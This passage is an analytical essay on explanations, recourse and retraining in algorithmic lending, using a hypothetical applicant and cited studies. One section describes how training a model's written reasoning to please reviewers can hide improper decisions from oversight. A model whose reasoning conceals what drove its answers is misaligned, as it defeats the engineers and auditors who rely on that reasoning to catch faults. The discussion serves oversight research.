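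Another reply is that organisations should use only models that people can read. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this in adversarial settings. Ana's lender uses a rule that is about as readable as a model can be, but the lender could still obscure the address term by sending her only attributions. A readable model protects her if she, or somebody acting for her, gets to read it.

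Researchers disagree about how much accuracy is lost by using simple models. Simple models did worse in Blattner and colleagues' simulation, but those models had only five inputs. Mohammadi and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful. A lender should at least have to try a readable model with more than five inputs before claiming that it needs a black box.

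Penalties for false explanations would deter a lender from inventing reasons, but not from switching to the average renter as the reference group, because the new attributions are true. To prevent that switch, a regulator would have to specify the explanation method, its settings and the reference group before the lender makes any decisions. The American commentary on refusal notices suggests two possible reference groups, and a regulator could require one of them or both. The lender could still choose a model with convenient explanations.

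Regulators could instead fine lenders for bad results, such as unequal approval rates. Blattner and colleagues consider this a useful addition but not a replacement. The results may take years to appear, and a regulator can't easily distinguish a bad model from bad luck. A lender that feared being fined for bad luck might become too cautious.

The last reply is that the people involved often want the same things. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) list different goals for developers, operators, auditors and affected people, but note that one person can have several of these roles. Cooperative and adversarial settings are certainly harder to separate than the labels suggest. One of Bordt and colleagues' examples of cooperation is a company that builds a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it, but the company also wants to sell the tool.

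Ana and her lender also have some interests in common. The lender makes money from people who repay, so if the missed payment was her old bank's mistake, correcting the record would let Ana qualify and gain the lender a good customer. Their interests are opposed on the address term, because if it turns out to be unfair to renters, the lender may have to reconsider many other refusals. So Ana can reasonably expect the lender to help her check the payment record, but she needs somebody else to decide what it has to explain about the address term.

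## How explanations change the system, and how changes undo explanations

If an examiner found that the address term was unfair to renters, Ana's lender would have to change its rule. Every letter it had already sent would then describe a rule it no longer used. Such a feedback loop works differently depending on who is responding.

| | Engineers | Operators | Affected people and overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
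| Response | Inspect the system and retrain it | Rely on it more or less, or send corrections | Complain, sue or protest |
| Who can change the system | The engineers themselves | The engineers, if the corrections reach them | Managers, courts or ministers |
| Time it takes | Days to retrain, but often months to see the results | Weeks to form habits, longer for a correction to take effect | Days to years |
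| Where it breaks | Nobody acts on the explanation, or the fix causes a new fault | Nobody reads the corrections, or an update makes old habits wrong | Nobody with the power to change the rule has to listen |

### Engineers retrain, and operators have to relearn

The engineers' loop is the shortest because they can both read the explanation and change the system. Suppose attributions lead the lender's engineers to suspect that the address weight is too high. They can retrain the model on better records, run it on old applications, and get new attributions overnight. Finding out whether the new weight predicts repayment any better takes much longer, because they have to wait for borrowers to repay or default.

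Each round also leaves the old explanations out of date. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping one lasting record of a model's behaviour for everyone to consult. The record includes readable rules that must reproduce every observed decision by the model. When a new decision contradicts the rules, an algorithm revises them and the record documents the change. This could spare engineers, operators and auditors from collecting separate and possibly conflicting explanations. But the proposal assumes that the model stays fixed. If the lender retrained its model every month, most of the record would soon describe models no longer in use.

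Operators respond to explanations by changing their own habits or by asking someone else to change the system. Changing habits is usually quicker, since a loan officer who notices that the system misjudges self-employed applicants can start checking those files that afternoon, while a request to correct the system has to reach an engineer who can change it. But the officer's new habits fit only the version of the system the officer was using when they formed.

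Suppose the system is right about 80 of 100 applications, and its 20 mistakes are about the 20 self-employed applicants. The officer has learned this, so she decides those 20 without the system and gets 15 right. Together they get 95 right. An update then raises the system's accuracy to 85. It now gets 15 of the 20 self-employed applicants right but makes 10 new mistakes about other people. The officer doesn't know this. She still decides the same 20 herself, getting 15 right, and accepts the system's other 80 answers, of which only 70 are now right. Although the system has improved, together they now get 85 right, ten fewer than before the update.

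The same thing happened in an experiment in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). Online workers had to decide whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could instead work out the answer themselves, which was always correct but earned nothing. Marvin's advice was right 80% of the time, so people who accepted all of it made no money on average. To make a profit, workers had to learn when its advice was wrong, for example on blue squares.

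Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85% for some of the workers. If the new version made mistakes only on some of the objects the old one had got wrong, such as small blue squares, people earned more than they would have without the update. If it made mistakes on new kinds of objects, they earned less than with the old, less accurate version, because they had to relearn its weaknesses. The game was artificial, and Marvin's mistakes followed a neater pattern than a loan officer is likely to see. An officer may therefore have less knowledge of the system's mistakes to lose, but would also take longer to notice that this knowledge was out of date.

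Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

For the loan officer's update, this is 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%. Updates to real models can score much lower. The researchers trained models on 200 examples and then again on 5,000, as a developer might when more data arrive. For a simple credit-risk model, accuracy improved but compatibility was only 66%, so the new version got wrong about a third of the cases the old version had got right. For a model predicting deaths in hospital, compatibility was 40%.

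Developers can raise the score by adding a penalty during training for mistakes on cases the old version got right. The researchers found that developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but beyond a point they had to trade one for the other. When an update adds new mistakes, operators need to know which kinds of case have changed. They can't learn that from a faithful explanation of the new model unless somebody compares it with the old one.

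### England's exam grades

Affected people usually have to go through someone else to change a system. This can take years, as it did in CK's case, though it took four days in England in 2020.

The UK closed its schools and cancelled the summer exams in 2020 because of Covid-19, so Ofqual, England's exams regulator, had to produce grades without exams. *The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020), a one-page diagram from the exam board Pearson, sets out the method. Ofqual first worked out the spread of grades at each school from its 2017 to 2019 results. It then adjusted that spread for how well the 2020 students had done in earlier exams compared with previous years' students. Finally, it laid the teachers' ranking of their students over the adjusted spread and read off each student's grade.

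Suppose a class has 20 students and its adjusted spread of grades allows two As. The student the teachers ranked third gets a B, even if they expected her to get an A. She can understand this in a minute. She can also see that her grade depends partly on students who left the school before her, and that the class would have received only two As however good she was.

The details were much less simple. Ofqual's technical report was 319 pages long, according to FE News' *Awarding GCSE, AS & A levels in summer 2020*. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), a review by the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, found that the exam regulators in all four UK countries published technical documents on results day but did not publish the full method in advance. They had also done little checking of individual students' results before results day, expecting appeals to deal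 with any problems.

Students received their A-level results on 13 August. The process had lowered nearly 40% of the marks, and protests followed, according to The Independent's *‘Worst-case scenario’*. On 17 August, the government announced that students would get the grades their teachers had estimated, or their calculated grades where those were higher. The official announcement, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, blamed "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes". The regulator apologised in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (2020) and said the burden of appeals on teachers was one reason for the change.

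This loop was probably so fast because a whole year group got its results on the same day, could compare them with the teachers' estimates, and knew which ministers to blame. A lender's customers, by contrast, get their refusals one at a time and rarely meet.

Newman, writing for Brookings, uses the protests to argue that explaining a system doesn't by itself make people trust it. Ofqual's chair came to a similar view. He told MPs that the "fundamental mistake" was to think the public would ever accept the system (BBC News, *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support*). He also wrote that it had failed to win confidence even where it worked exactly as intended (Civil Service World, *A-Level row*).

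It is harder to say how much the explanation contributed to the protests. Many students would have been angry about a lower grade whatever the method. But knowing the method gave them a shared objection to the rule, beyond disappointment with their own grades.

The objection was only partly right. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation, the regulators' own analyses showed that gaps in results between groups of students had not widened, but the perception that poorer students had lost out was a key cause of the anger. A method can leave those gaps unchanged and still be unfair to an excellent student at a school with poor past results. Public pressure can stop a bad rule quickly, but someone still has to design a better one. This protest ended with the rule being withdrawn rather than repaired, and the following January the education secretary promised to trust "teachers rather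 than algorithms".

### Ana applies again

Constant retraining suits engineers, but applicants need the system to stay the same while they follow its advice.

Ana closes both her credit lines, which brings her score to 6 − 3 − 0 + 2 = 5, and applies again. The lender has been giving many refused applicants the same advice for two years. In its older records, people with many credit lines were often short of money, so the number of lines was a useful warning sign. Now thousands of people have closed lines without becoming better off, and the number barely predicts who will repay. Before Ana's second application arrives, the engineers drop that input. Because the average applicant used to lose two points for it, they also move the cut-off from 5 to 7.

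| What Ana does | Score under the old rule (5 needed) | Score under the new rule (7 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3, refused | 5, refused |
| Closes both credit lines | 5, approved | 5, refused |
| Earns €10,000 more | 5, approved | 7, approved |
| Has the missed payment removed | 6, approved | 8, approved |
| Stays two more years | 5, approved | 7, approved |

When the lender refused her, any one of four changes would have been enough. Only the one she made has stopped working. She still scores 5, and she no longer has the credit lines to use in an emergency. The lender's advice was accurate when it gave it, and the engineers were right to drop an input that no longer predicted anything.

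The new rule also affects people who never received the advice. Someone with no credit lines never lost points for them, so dropping the input doesn't raise their score, but they now need a score of 7 instead of 5 to get a loan. If they score 6, they would have got a loan last month but will now be refused.

### How often retraining undoes advice

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, tested whether recourse still works after retraining. They trained a model on one dataset and generated advice for the people it refused. They then trained the same type of model on a newer or different version of the data and checked the advice against it. The data were American bail decisions from 1978 and 1980, school results from Jordan and Kuwait, and the German Credit data before and after a correction.

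Retraining invalidated anywhere from none to all of the advice. With logistic regression, the simple type of model most like the rule at Ana's lender, more than 96% of the advice failed on the bail data but less than 8% failed on the credit data. Both bail models were about 95% accurate, so a lender can't assume that its advice is still valid because its model is still performing well. No type of model reliably kept the advice valid. With random forests, less than 1% of the bail advice failed, but over a third of the credit advice did.

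Advice that asks little of the applicant is especially fragile. Recourse programs look for the smallest change that works, which usually takes the applicant just past the cut-off, where a small shift in the rule is enough to undo it. Rawal and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that changes requiring less effort are more likely to fail after an update. Closing both credit lines took Ana to exactly 5, so it would have failed even if the lender had kept the input and raised the cut-off by half a point. A lender could advise people to aim higher, but then they would have to do more than the current rule requires.

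### Predictions that change what they predict

The data at Ana's lender changed because of the advice, whereas in those tests it changed for unrelated reasons. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, if a bank charges someone a high interest rate because it thinks they are likely to default, the higher payments make default more likely.

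Let θ stand for the model's settings, D(θ) for the cases that result when people use a model with those settings, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's error on a case Z. When engineers retrain, they choose the settings with the lowest average error on the cases that the last model produced. A model θ* is performatively stable if retraining gives the same model back:

θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z from D(θ*)

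D contains θ* and not θ, because the engineers are fitting a model to data that the current model has already shaped.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for loans. Suppose 70% of a risky group of borrowers would default at ordinary interest rates. The lender predicts 70% and charges them more, and 74% default. It retrains its model, predicts 74% and raises the rate again, and 74.8% default. After more rounds, both the prediction and the default rate settle at 75%. The prediction is now correct, but only because the lender's higher rates made some borrowers default who would otherwise have repaid. A stable model can therefore be bad for the people it makes predictions about. It may also be less accurate than another model that shifts people's behaviour in a way that makes them easier to predict.

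Stability does clearly help explanation in one way, because last year's explanation is still true if retraining no longer changes the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining will reach a stable model if the error measure is suitably well behaved and small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. If any of their conditions fails, retraining may never settle. A later survey, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes similar results for more complicated settings, and each result needs some condition of this kind. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports related findings for language models.

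Recourse advice probably makes these conditions harder to meet. It leads a large number of refused applicants to make the same change to the same input, when they would otherwise have tried many different things. A small adjustment to the rule can then change what they all do.

### Advice that changes the data

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) examines when advice stays valid after people follow it. In its example, a company uses a model to choose software engineers for interview. Past applicants did well if they had a master's degree or often posted code on GitHub, the code-sharing site. A degree makes people better engineers, while posting code is mostly a sign that someone is already a good one, and free tools can generate the posts automatically. If the company advises rejected applicants to post more, GitHub activity stops being a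 good sign of skill, and the retrained model no longer uses it.

The paper calls features such as the degree causes of being qualified, and features such as the posts effects of it. Closing unused credit lines is like posting more code because it changes a sign of financial trouble without reducing the trouble. The researchers compared improvement-focused recourse, which looks for the easiest action that would make the person qualified, with ordinary counterfactuals and with Karimi and colleagues' causal recourse.

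Counterfactuals and causal recourse are designed only to get the person accepted, so they can recommend changing a sign of the outcome instead of a cause. Improvement-focused recourse recommends changing only causes. In a test using real data on college students' grades, the share of people accepted after following counterfactuals or causal recourse fell by nearly 80% once the model was retrained. With improvement-focused advice, the share didn't fall in any of the settings tested. The researchers deliberately made signs easier to change than causes, so the 80% drop shows how badly ordinary advice can fail but isn't an estimate of how often it does.

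In theory, even advice to make a real improvement can fail. In one of the paper's examples, the people whom the company rejects and advises to get a degree work less independently than those who already had one. Once they have their degrees, a degree predicts less than it used to. If a fifth of the data used to retrain the model come from people who followed the advice, the new model rejects everybody with a degree and an active GitHub account, including those who had both from the start. König and colleagues identify common conditions under which this can't happen, and advise organisations to recommend only changes that could make the applicant better qualified.

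By that standard, the lender should have told Ana about the €10,000 of income, which would have helped her repay and would still have got her the loan under the new rule. But improvements are often slow and expensive. A lender that followed the advice strictly would have had nothing to offer her within three months, though it could still have corrected her payment record.

### When there are only so many loans

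Advice can also fail without any retraining if the lender has a fixed number of loans to give. When many refused applicants raise their scores to the cut-off, more people qualify than there are loans, and the lender has to raise the cut-off. Jabbari (2026) simulated this in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, using four real datasets and two artificial ones. When everyone was told to aim for the old cut-off, applicants put in effort but the share who succeeded hardly increased.

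Telling people to aim higher worked better. In one simulation with California income data, about half of the refused applicants were accepted when the advice anticipated the new cut-off. Giving everyone the same higher target achieved this with less effort from applicants (0.61 on the study's scale) than tailoring targets to each person (1.11). Advising fewer people also helped, since some would have made the effort and still been refused. On another income dataset, however, a policy that chose whom to advise recommended action to 84% of the eligible men and only 67% of the eligible women.

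Advice doesn't increase the number of loans, so every applicant who succeeds takes a place from someone else. In Jabbari's main setting, the lender accepts 40% of applicants. Even if it gave every loan to people it had first refused, a third of those people would still go without. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) studies a similar competition in which new applicants keep arriving, and looks for advice that will get someone accepted within a set number of rounds. A time limit like this would have helped Ana, who had no way of knowing how long her advice would last.

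### When following advice adds mistakes

Advice can also do harm while it still works. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) shows that advice can increase a lender's mistakes even if the rule stays the same and every applicant who follows the advice truly improves.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and refuses 100 people who each have a 10% chance. About 10 of them would have repaid, so the lender makes about 10 mistakes. All 100 then follow its advice and improve their chances just enough to reach 50%. The lender approves them and about 50 default, so it makes about 50 mistakes. If they had only gamed the rule and their chances were still 10%, it would have made about 90.

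Mistakes increase because people move from a region where the lender was fairly sure about them to the cut-off, where it is least sure. For the best possible model, if those who follow the advice really improve,

increase in error rate = s × (½ − p)

where s is the share of all applicants who are refused and follow the advice, and p is their original chance of repaying. Since the lender refuses people only when p is below ½, the error rate always rises. In one of the paper's artificial examples it rose from about 0.1 to 0.31. It also rose in most of the experiments on real data, though with exceptions. On census data, one combination of model and advice cut the error rate from 0.15 to 0.05.

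Fokkema and colleagues call recourse harmful when it raises the error rate, but that definition seems too narrow. In the example, 50 people can now repay a loan instead of 10. If a default costs the lender as much as a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even on the 100 new loans. The people who default may well be worse off than if they had been refused again. That is a good reason to advise applicants to go well past the cut-off, which would also protect them against small changes in the rule.

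A lender that expects people to follow its advice can also move the cut-off in advance, so that the same people get loans as before. If their improvements are real, the lender gets safer borrowers, but some of them had to work for a loan they would have got anyway. If people are only gaming the rule, the decisions stay the same and everyone's effort is wasted. The new rule at Ana's lender has much the same effect by accident. For anyone who had two credit lines, it gives the same decision that the old rule gave before they closed them.

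### Explanations that someone has optimised

Explanations can lose their value as evidence, just as the number of credit lines did once people had a reason to change it. Suppose Ana's lender tries several versions of its refusal letter and keeps the one that leads to the fewest complaints. Even if every version is true, the managers can no longer take a fall in complaints as a sign that decisions are improving, because they chose the letter to reduce complaints. The feedback loop from applicants' complaints to a better rule then stops working, perhaps without anyone noticing.

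When a system writes its own explanations, training can automatically make them uninformative. Suppose 10% of a model's decisions depend on something improper, and its written reasoning looks suspicious in 60% of those cases and in 5% of the others. When a reviewer reads reasoning that looks fine, the chance of a problem falls from 10% to about 4.5%, so the reasoning is useful evidence. The developer then rewards the model for reasoning that reviewers like, and suspicious passages become equally rare in both kinds of case. Reasoning that looks fine now leaves the chance of a problem at 10%, so the reviewer learns nothing from it about whether the decision was proper, even though it may be clearer and more pleasant to read.

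This puts two groups of readers in conflict. Operators and affected people want reasoning that is short, clear and free of other people's private details, which training can provide. Engineers and auditors looking for faults want reasoning that nobody has trained to look good, even if it is long and confusing. A model's reasoning can already leave out things that affected its answer, and such training could make it even less useful to them.

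Developers could serve both groups by leaving the original reasoning alone and having a separate program write a version for users. OpenAI did something like this in 2024, when it showed users of its o1 model a summary of the reasoning and kept the original for inspection. In 2025, its researchers advised developers against putting strong training pressure directly on the reasoning of their most capable models. But users then get a text written to suit them and can't compare it with the original, so somebody with access to both would have to check that the summary leaves out nothing important.

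Even asking operators whether an explanation was helpful can make the system harder to fix. If the developer uses their answers to train the reasoning itself, the feedback gradually destroys the evidence that engineers rely on to correct the system. Engineers can still inspect the original reasoning if the developer uses the answers only to improve the summaries.

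## Assigning explanations, access and powers in a working system

Ana's lender has to decide who gets which information, what they may do with it, and how anyone will know whether it worked. It can do this in six steps:

1. List everyone who builds, uses, oversees or supplies data to the system, and everyone it affects.
2. Write down what each of them must be able to do.
3. Decide whether an explanation is the right way to make that possible.
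4. Decide what each explanation contains and who has access to it.
5. Give somebody the power to act on it.
6. Set a test and a deadline.

A lender that starts at step 4, by buying a program that computes attributions, may never ask whether anyone can do anything with them.

The list in step 1 should include people outside the lender. Ana's old bank belongs on the list because it reported the missed payment and may have to correct its own records. If another company supplies the scoring rule, the lender needs a contract that lets it inspect the rule and rerun old decisions.

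For step 2, *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on software requirements, offers a template in which a system must be explainable to a particular group, in a particular context, with respect to a particular thing. The lender might write, "A refused applicant, reading our letter at home without expert help, can tell which entries in their record lowered their score." This requirement is much easier to test than "our decisions are transparent", but it only covers what the applicant learns. The lender should also state what the applicant can do next, such as getting a wrong entry corrected within 14 days.

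### Whether accurate systems need explanations

At step 3, the lender may find that some people need something other than an explanation. Some philosophers go further and argue that a system doesn't have to be explainable if it is accurate enough.

*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) summarises Alex John London's 2019 argument that doctors often can't explain why their treatments work, so it makes little sense to hold AI to a higher standard. A hospital that chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to explain will miss more diseases and order more unnecessary tests. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain.

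More generally, Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want to interpret a model for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. If they treat interpretation as the goal, they may overlook other ways to achieve that purpose. Krishnan thinks, for instance, that knowing how outcomes differ between groups is enough to find discrimination.

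One reply is that people are owed reasons even if the reasons don't improve the results. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model to evaluate its teachers, and according to *The Right to Explanation*, teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why the city had fired them. Evidence that most of the dismissals were correct wouldn't have helped a teacher whose own dismissal was a mistake. *Why reliabilism is not enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) adds that reliability alone doesn't make a system morally justified. The address term at Ana's lender might predict repayment well and still be unfair to renters.

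Buijsman replies differently, accepting for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter. An accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because a person usually decides whether to follow its output. In one experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI that was right 86% of the time. They were right 55.5% of the time without it and 53.9% with it, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters given an AI that was 85% accurate did worse and put in less effort than those given one that was 75% accurate. Buijsman adds that without reasons, mistakes are harder to challenge or prevent from happening again, so outcomes also suffer in the long run.

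This is good evidence that accuracy isn't enough, but weaker evidence that explanations are the remedy. Buijsman acknowledges that attributions and counterfactuals have made little or no difference in most experiments. The suggested reason is that they didn't give people real understanding, since people who saw them were no better at predicting what the system would do. In a more encouraging study that used reasoning puzzles, people whose chatbot gave only answers relied on it more than people whose chatbot also explained them, and they kept relying on it when it started making more mistakes. So explanations might be most valuable to the lender's officers just after a bad update. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better decisions despite these problems, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to replace it.

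Babic and colleagues would ask for a justification instead. They argue that a system that allocates donated organs should be judged on whether the pattern of who receives them is fair. They compare this with an appeals court, which checks a trial judge's decision for errors and unsound reasons without trying to discover the judge's true motives. The comparison is helpful, but a trial judge has at least stated some reasons. If a system produces only a score, someone at the lender has to state the reasons and defend them.

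The lender can avoid settling this dispute for every system by asking what each person on its list could do only with an explanation. A manager who wants to know how often the rule is wrong needs test results, while Ana needs to see her payment record and know how much it counted.

The lender could also use the system only to approve applications. Buijsman describes a health insurer that automatically pays claims with high scores and sends the rest to employees, who decide without help from the AI. A person can then explain every rejection. If Ana's lender did the same, it would approve everyone who scored 5 or more, and an officer who hadn't seen the score would decide Ana's application. This would take more staff, and the officers might make worse decisions than the rule. If the lender approved Ana's brother automatically, she could also still ask why the rule sent her own application to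 an officer.

### Testing, audit, appeal and compensation

The main alternatives to explanation are testing, audit, appeal and compensation. Testing compares the system's answers with known right ones and is the best way to measure accuracy, but only on the question tested. In one well-known case, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The records did show this, because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home would have endangered these patients. A doctor who could read the model might have noticed the problem immediately, although the hospital could also have avoided it by using the model only for the question it had been tested on.

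An outside auditor can compare results across groups. At Ana's lender, an audit could show whether renters are refused more often than homeowners who are equally likely to repay, as far as the repayment data allow. It probably wouldn't uncover a false entry in one person's file.

Appeals can correct individual mistakes, but most people need some information before they will appeal, so explanations and appeals work best together. The lender can reduce the burden on applicants by automatically reviewing some refusals, such as those that depended on one disputed entry.

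Compensation doesn't require anyone to understand the model. If the lender paid €200 whenever it reversed a refusal because of a wrong record, it would have a reason to check records before refusing people. The payment would also help someone like Ana cover the cost of the delay. But somebody still has to discover the mistake, and €200 doesn't replace a loan she needed in March. A lender might also decide that paying is cheaper than fixing the fault, so the regulator should track how many payments it makes.

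The lender should test every version of the rule, let an auditor compare groups, explain each refusal, and offer an appeal with compensation for delay, because each of these measures makes up for weaknesses in the others.

### One record for four groups

For steps 4 to 6, the lender should keep one record of each decision and give each group a different view of it. The lender's software should write the record when the decision is made, so nobody has to reconstruct it later. Ana's record would contain her four inputs and their sources, the version of the rule, her score of 3, what the officer saw and did, the letter she received, and any advice with its expiry date. The lender would add corrections and appeals without deleting earlier entries.

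When Ana closes her credit lines and applies again, the lender creates another record, which points to the new rule and its cut-off of 7. Anyone with access can run her new data through both versions and see that the old rule would have approved her. Without version numbers, the lender might honestly tell her that she hadn't improved her application enough.

| Group | Must be able to | Sees | Can change | Test and deadline |
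|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Find a fault, fix it and confirm the fix | Inputs, scores and repayments for each version, without names | The rule, including a return to an earlier version | Find and fix a planted fault within five working days |
| Loan officers | Accept right advice and reject wrong advice | The application, the source of each input, and the version's known mistakes | A wrong entry, or the decision itself | Do better with the system than either does alone on 100 old cases, before each new version goes live |
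| Regulator | Question the lender and impose consequences | Everything, in confidence, with a way to run each version | Through legal orders, the rule and past refusals | Reproduce 50 past decisions and get reasons from the person responsible within ten working days |
| Applicants | Understand a refusal, contest it or act on it | Their own data and its sources, the reasons, any advice and its expiry date, and whom to contact | A wrong entry, by demanding a correction and a new decision | Get a planted error corrected and a new decision within 14 days |

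The numbers are invented, and a real lender should set its deadlines by how quickly delay does harm. The lender can't give the regulator legal powers, but it can name a manager who must answer the regulator's questions. It should also name someone responsible for each of the other rows, or a missed deadline will have no consequences.

The table also shows what the lender shouldn't share. Engineers don't need names to compare two versions, and applicants don't need other people's records. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) points out that many explanations can fit the same set of decisions. Engineers, the regulator and applicants need a faithful one, which reflects how the system actually made those decisions. An officer checking a single answer may find a bank statement more useful than an explanation.

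### Official guidance and newer proposals

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sorts explanations by what they contain. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* lists six types:

| Type | What it covers | At Ana's lender |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in plain language | How her income and missed payment affected her score |
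| Responsibility | Who develops and manages the system, and who can review a decision | The review team's contact details and how long a review takes |
| Data | What data the organisation used, and how | Her four inputs, their sources and the past loans behind the weights |
| Fairness | Steps to avoid bias, and whether the person was treated equitably | How the rule treats renters |
| Safety and performance | Steps to make the system accurate, reliable and secure | How often the rule is wrong |
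| Impact | Steps to monitor effects on people and society | What the lender knows about the effects of its refusals |

Each type of explanation can cover how people built and ran the system, or the outcome in one case. The guidance also allows for the different levels of detail that staff, affected people and auditors need. Its advice on responsibility is that an organisation should tell people how long a review will take, what the reviewer will consider, and how the reviewer will present the new decision.

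The lender could use the six types as a checklist for the "Sees" column of its table. They are less useful for the other columns, because a lender could supply all six and still have a reviewer who can't change anything. The guidance offers advice, not trial results, so it isn't evidence that people who receive all six types can do more.

The lasting record that Müller and colleagues propose is closer to the lender's shared record. They separate the record from the explanations, which people obtain through "interfaces" designed for particular questions, so the lender could add a new kind of letter without changing the evidence behind it. But they have tried the idea only as a proof of concept, on a small neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three age groups, and the developers, auditors and wholesalers in their example are imaginary. Their method also uses LIME to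 choose which inputs each readable rule should mention, so LIME's mistakes can end up in the record. The lender would also need a separate record for every version of its rule.

Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes measuring how many of a system's decisions the organisation can't explain well enough. The score for each explanation is

quality = 0.5 × coverage + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

where coverage is how much of the prediction the eight most important inputs account for, agreement is how similarly SHAP and LIME rank the inputs, and stability is how little explanations of similar cases change from week to week. A decision counts as unexplained if even its best explanation scores below 0.75. An explanation with 0.9 for coverage, 0.4 for agreement and 0.9 for stability would just pass, with exactly 0.75.

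Pathak tried this for a year on a fraud-detection system that handled 50,000 transactions a day. Accuracy stayed at about 98%, but the share of unexplained decisions rose from 11% to 23%, and it was 62% among transactions above $10,000. If those figures are right, an organisation that watches only accuracy, or only an average, can miss a serious problem.

The study's main claim, that the method predicted a failed audit six months in advance, is much weaker. The share was 17% in week 26, and Pathak reports that it was rising by 0.8 percentage points a week. At that rate it would have reached about 38% by the audit in week 52. The actual share was 23%, below the 25% limit that the system supposedly broke.

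The score also measures the wrong thing for applicants. Ana's attributions would probably score well, because they cover all four inputs and wouldn't change from week to week while the rule stayed the same. But they would still attribute nothing to the credit lines she could close. Of the two newer proposals, only Pathak's has been tried in a working system, and neither has been shown to help an applicant correct a record or get a loan. The lender could adopt the weekly measurement of gaps, but it should count failed tasks instead, such as planted errors that nobody corrected.

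### What it costs to honour advice

A lender that tells people how to get a loan should say whether it will still approve those who follow its advice if the rule changes. Suppose Ana's lender promises to approve anyone who makes the recommended change within six months, and all 200 refused applicants it has advised do so. It earns €60 on each repaid loan and loses €500 on each default.

| | Closed credit lines | Raised income |
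|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 120 | 80 |
| Default rate | 20% | 8% |
| Earned from repaid loans | 96 × €60 = €5,760 | 73.6 × €60 = €4,416 |
| Lost on defaults | 24 × €500 = €12,000 | 6.4 × €500 = €3,200 |
| **Result** | **−€6,240** | **+€1,216** |

Honouring all the advice costs the lender €5,024. The lender gains €60 from each borrower who repays and loses €500 on each who defaults, so it makes money on a group only if fewer than about 10.7% default. The default rate is below that for people who raised their income and well above it for people who only closed credit lines.

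The lender could protect itself by recommending only changes that make repayment more likely, as König and colleagues advise. But this restriction would harm some applicants, and the lender's accounts wouldn't show it. Some of the 120 people who closed credit lines had no realistic way to earn more, so they would have received no advice they could follow. Of the 120, 96 repaid their loans, although the 24 who defaulted may be worse off for having borrowed.

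The fairest solution is probably to honour the advice already given until it expires, and to stop advising new applicants to close credit lines. People like Ana gave up their credit lines because the lender told them it would work, and the lender can bear a one-off loss of €5,024 more easily than they can bear another refusal. It could offer smaller loans to people who can't raise their income. Halving the loan would roughly halve the loss on each default, though the smaller loan may not cover what someone needs. If the lender can offer nothing, it should say so and still check the applicant's record for mistakes.

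### Signs of failure

An assessor can look for several signs that the arrangement isn't working:

- The lender reruns a past decision with the version named in the record and gets a different score.
- It puts a new version into use without repeating the loan officers' test.
- Reviewers reject appeals that contain a planted error and proof of it, or correct the record without making a new decision.
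- Complaints fall after the lender rewrites its letters, but reviewers correct no more planted errors than before.
- Letters give advice without an expiry date, or nobody counts the people who followed it and were refused again.
- The manager named as responsible for a version has left, and nobody has taken over.
- Reports give one average for all applicants, with no separate figures for renters or for large loans.

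The assessor should also check whether anyone opens the explanations. In experiments on loan decisions summarised by Harvard, people with a profit incentive were more likely to avoid explanations that might reveal discrimination. When the researchers replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, the effect of the incentive almost disappeared. So if officers earn a bonus for profitable loans and rarely open the explanations for refused renters, they may be avoiding signs of discrimination. The lender could show the explanation automatically before an officer confirms a refusal, or stop tying the bonus to profit.
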